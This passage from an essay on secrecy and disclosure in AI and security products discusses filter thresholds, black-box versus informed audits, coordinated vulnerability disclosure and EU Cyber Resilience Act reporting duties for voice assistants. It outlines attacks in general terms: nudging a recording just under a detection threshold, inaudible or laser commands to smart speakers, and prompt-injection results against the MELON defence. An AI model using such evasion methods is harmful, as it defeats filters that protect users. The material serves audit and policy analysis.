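The difference that most favours secrecy concerns metrics, the scores that a system is built to improve or that its filters use. Hall and colleagues accept that publishing metrics can make them easier to game, and say that security has no good analogue. That second claim seems too strong. Spam filters and antivirus programs are security products, and the attackers in the Proofpoint and Cylance cases benefited from knowing how the products' scoring worked.

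AI developers have also given safety as a reason for secrecy. OpenAI left the model's size, training data and training method out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing both competition and the safety implications of large models. Readers can't tell how much each reason contributed. OpenAI also withheld far more than a filter's threshold, for which secrecy is easier to justify. If a smart speaker blocks any recording that scores above 0.80 for suspicious sound, an attacker who knows the threshold and can calculate the score at home can adjust a recording until it scores 0.79, without ever triggering an alert.

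Without that information, the attacker has to probe the real filter, which takes time and gives the maker a chance to notice. Withholding it helps only for a while, because trial and error eventually reveals a threshold. How much it helps also depends on what the maker withholds. Fenaux and colleagues found that revealing only whether an image classifier had a defence worsened the defender's results by about one percentage point at most, and xAI publishes Grok's system prompt.

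A sensible compromise is to publish the filter's purpose, how often informed testers got past it and how often it blocks genuine requests, but to share the threshold and the exact features only with testers and auditors. Auditors need both. Hall and colleagues warn that anyone who analyses a system with its metrics removed is likely to understand it only partly. Nasr and colleagues, some of whom worked for AI developers, also wanted human testers to know the details of every defence.

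### What auditors miss from outside

An auditor with black-box access can show that a system fails, but has more trouble showing that it is safe. Based on the tests of MELON, the defence that runs a model twice, an auditor who knew nothing about its design would have reported that it stopped 24% of automated attacks, while an informed auditor would have reported 5%. The uninformed audit would have made the defence look almost five times as effective. These figures cover one defence and one kind of attack, and the error could be smaller or larger elsewhere.

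Some problems are very hard to detect from outside. The researchers who got past Cylance's filter found its bias toward a video game by studying the program on their own computer. If they had seen only a yes or no for each file, they might have needed a very large number of guesses. An auditor with only black-box access can also say little about why a system failed, and critics cited in Hall and colleagues' longer version warn that this makes repairs harder to find.

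The longer version lists proposals to share the model, its weights or its training data, and reports little consensus about which of these an outsider needs. The access needed probably depends on the claim being checked. An auditor checking that a lock's server refuses a wrong PIN needs a test account and the server's code, but not the recogniser's weights. The auditor does need the weights to check that no hidden command in a song can reach the lock, because an attacker may have a closely related public model.

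A maker worried about leaks can have the auditor test the model on the maker's own machines, where it can record what the auditor does and prevent copying of the weights. The published audit should state what access the auditor had, since "an independent firm found no serious flaws" could describe either a week examining the source code or an afternoon testing a speaker bought from a shop.

### Reporting a flaw in private

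Researchers whom the company never hired need a different arrangement, because they already know the secret when the company first hears from them. Under full disclosure, they publish everything at once. Coordinated disclosure gives the maker time to act first. For a speaker it would usually go like this:

1. A researcher finds that an inaudible command opens the door, and looks for the maker's security contact.
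2. The researcher reports it privately, with enough detail for the maker to reproduce it.
3. The maker confirms the flaw, works out which products have it, and agrees a publication date with the researcher.
4. The maker repairs the flaw and delivers the update, or tells customers how to protect themselves if it can't repair existing speakers.
5. The researcher and the maker publish, so that the remaining owners can act and other makers can check their own products.

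Someone who finds a flaw may struggle even to report it. In *The systems that no one will test*, Perone (2026) describes finding a flaw in 2020 that exposed the records of any Brazilian, including whether someone was in witness protection. He had trouble finding the right person to call, and the official who answered did not believe him at first. Once he explained the problem, the agency fixed it very quickly. A published contact address would have let him report it sooner, at almost no cost.

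The length of the delay is the hardest thing to agree on. If other people independently find the same flaw at an average rate of r a week, the chance that nobody else has found it after t weeks is

e^(−r × t)

If a flaw is independently rediscovered once every ten weeks on average, there is a 37% chance that nobody else finds it during a ten-week delay. If it is rediscovered every two weeks, the chance is under 1%. As AI makes flaws easier to find, the rate of discovery probably rises, so long embargoes protect less than they used to. The PHP embargo lasted about ten weeks, and at least four organisations found the flaw separately in that time.

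AI models fit this process less well than ordinary software does. Retraining is slow and may not remove the flaw, and it is often unclear whom to tell. If a researcher finds a weakness in a public recogniser, every company that fine-tuned it may be affected, and nobody has a list of those companies. Hall and colleagues add that the people in the training data may also have an interest, which can conflict with the developer's or the user's. They advise against simply copying the procedures of computer security. They cite a framework by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee that covers flaws in AI beyond security vulnerabilities.

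Legal restrictions may be the bigger obstacle. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the testing that would find flaws, and that developers have targeted some researchers for their work. They also cite a 2024 case in which researchers extracted part of OpenAI's models and had to redact some findings. That case seems less worrying than the others, because OpenAI had permitted the attack and the researchers published their method. Researchers can redact a particular model's weights and still disclose a flaw properly, but a rule against testing prevents them from finding flaws to report.

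### What European law requires

Makers who sell voice assistants in the European Union can no longer choose freely whom to tell. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts "smart home general purpose virtual assistants" in class I of its "important" products. The maker of a class I product may assess its own compliance only if it has fully applied a recognised European standard or certification scheme. Otherwise, an independent body must take part in the assessment.

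A product's class depends on its main purpose. The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation 2025/2392* (2025) describes the classes. The assistant class covers products whose core functionality is to communicate on the public internet and process requests in natural language, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, which quotes the description. A smartphone does not count as a password manager just because it contains one, according to text reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law. By the same reasoning, a smart speaker probably belongs in the assistant class, while a phone that includes Siri probably does not.

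From 11 December 2027, makers will have to design new products to limit their attack surface, including external interfaces, and must not sell them with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They will also have to:

- list the product's software components, at least at the top level;
- test its security regularly and repair vulnerabilities without delay;
- supply security updates free of charge, normally for at least five years;
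- adopt a coordinated disclosure policy and give an address for reports;
- publish information about vulnerabilities once an update is available.

A maker with a good reason may delay that last step until users have had a chance to install the update. The delay may be worth little, since an attacker with a capable AI model can compare the old and new software within hours.

The maker must also warn customers about known or foreseeable circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that could create significant security risks. A maker that knows its speaker can be controlled by a laser through a window would struggle to justify not telling customers where to put the speaker. But these duties do not require the maker to publish its weights or thresholds. It must give authorities the documents they need to check compliance, and the authorities must protect trade secrets, including source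 code.

ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), a draft European standard from April, gives more detail. It limits products to the physical interfaces they need and, by default, to the logical interfaces they need, which should rule out a factory test command left switched on. The draft counts the microphone as an interface. It also requires authentication for functions that can cause harm, and how strong the authentication must be depends on the possible harm and on who can get near the device.

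The ETSI draft gives a private house as an example of a place where the user or trusted people fully control physical access, and it generally requires less authentication there than in a shared area of a building. That is reasonable for a keypad in the hall but doubtful for a microphone, which someone can reach from the street by shouting or from a bell tower with a laser. ETSI warned that the draft could still change substantially before its planned publication in the second half of 2026.

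### The 24-hour report

One part of the Act is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Three days later, Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the reporting website was live. ENISA is the EU's cybersecurity agency.

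Suppose a maker learns at nine on Monday morning that burglars are opening doors with an inaudible command. It has until nine on Tuesday to send an early warning, and until nine on Thursday to describe the product, the general nature of the attack and any countermeasures. It must send a final report within 14 days of a repair or workaround becoming available. It must also tell affected users, and if it doesn't do so in time, the authorities may tell them instead. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

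*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, guidance from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, ties the reporting deadline to reliable evidence that a malicious actor is exploiting the flaw. A researcher's laboratory demonstration would not normally trigger the deadline, though the maker or the researcher may report the flaw voluntarily.

The reporting duty also covers older speakers. According to the Irish guidance, it applies if they are currently available on the EU market, but the Act itself extends it to products placed on the market before December 2027 without mentioning that condition. A company with thousands of discontinued speakers still in people's homes should not assume it is exempt.

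The report goes to a national incident-response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The national team then passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold. A collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to an attacker, so the law limits who sees them. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the team that first receives a report may delay sharing it in exceptional circumstances, on justified security grounds. The team makes this decision, though the maker can request a delay and say how sensitive the information is.

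A narrower British law, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, took effect in April 2024. Makers of connected consumer devices may not give every unit the same default password. They must also publish a way to report security problems and the minimum period for which they will supply updates.
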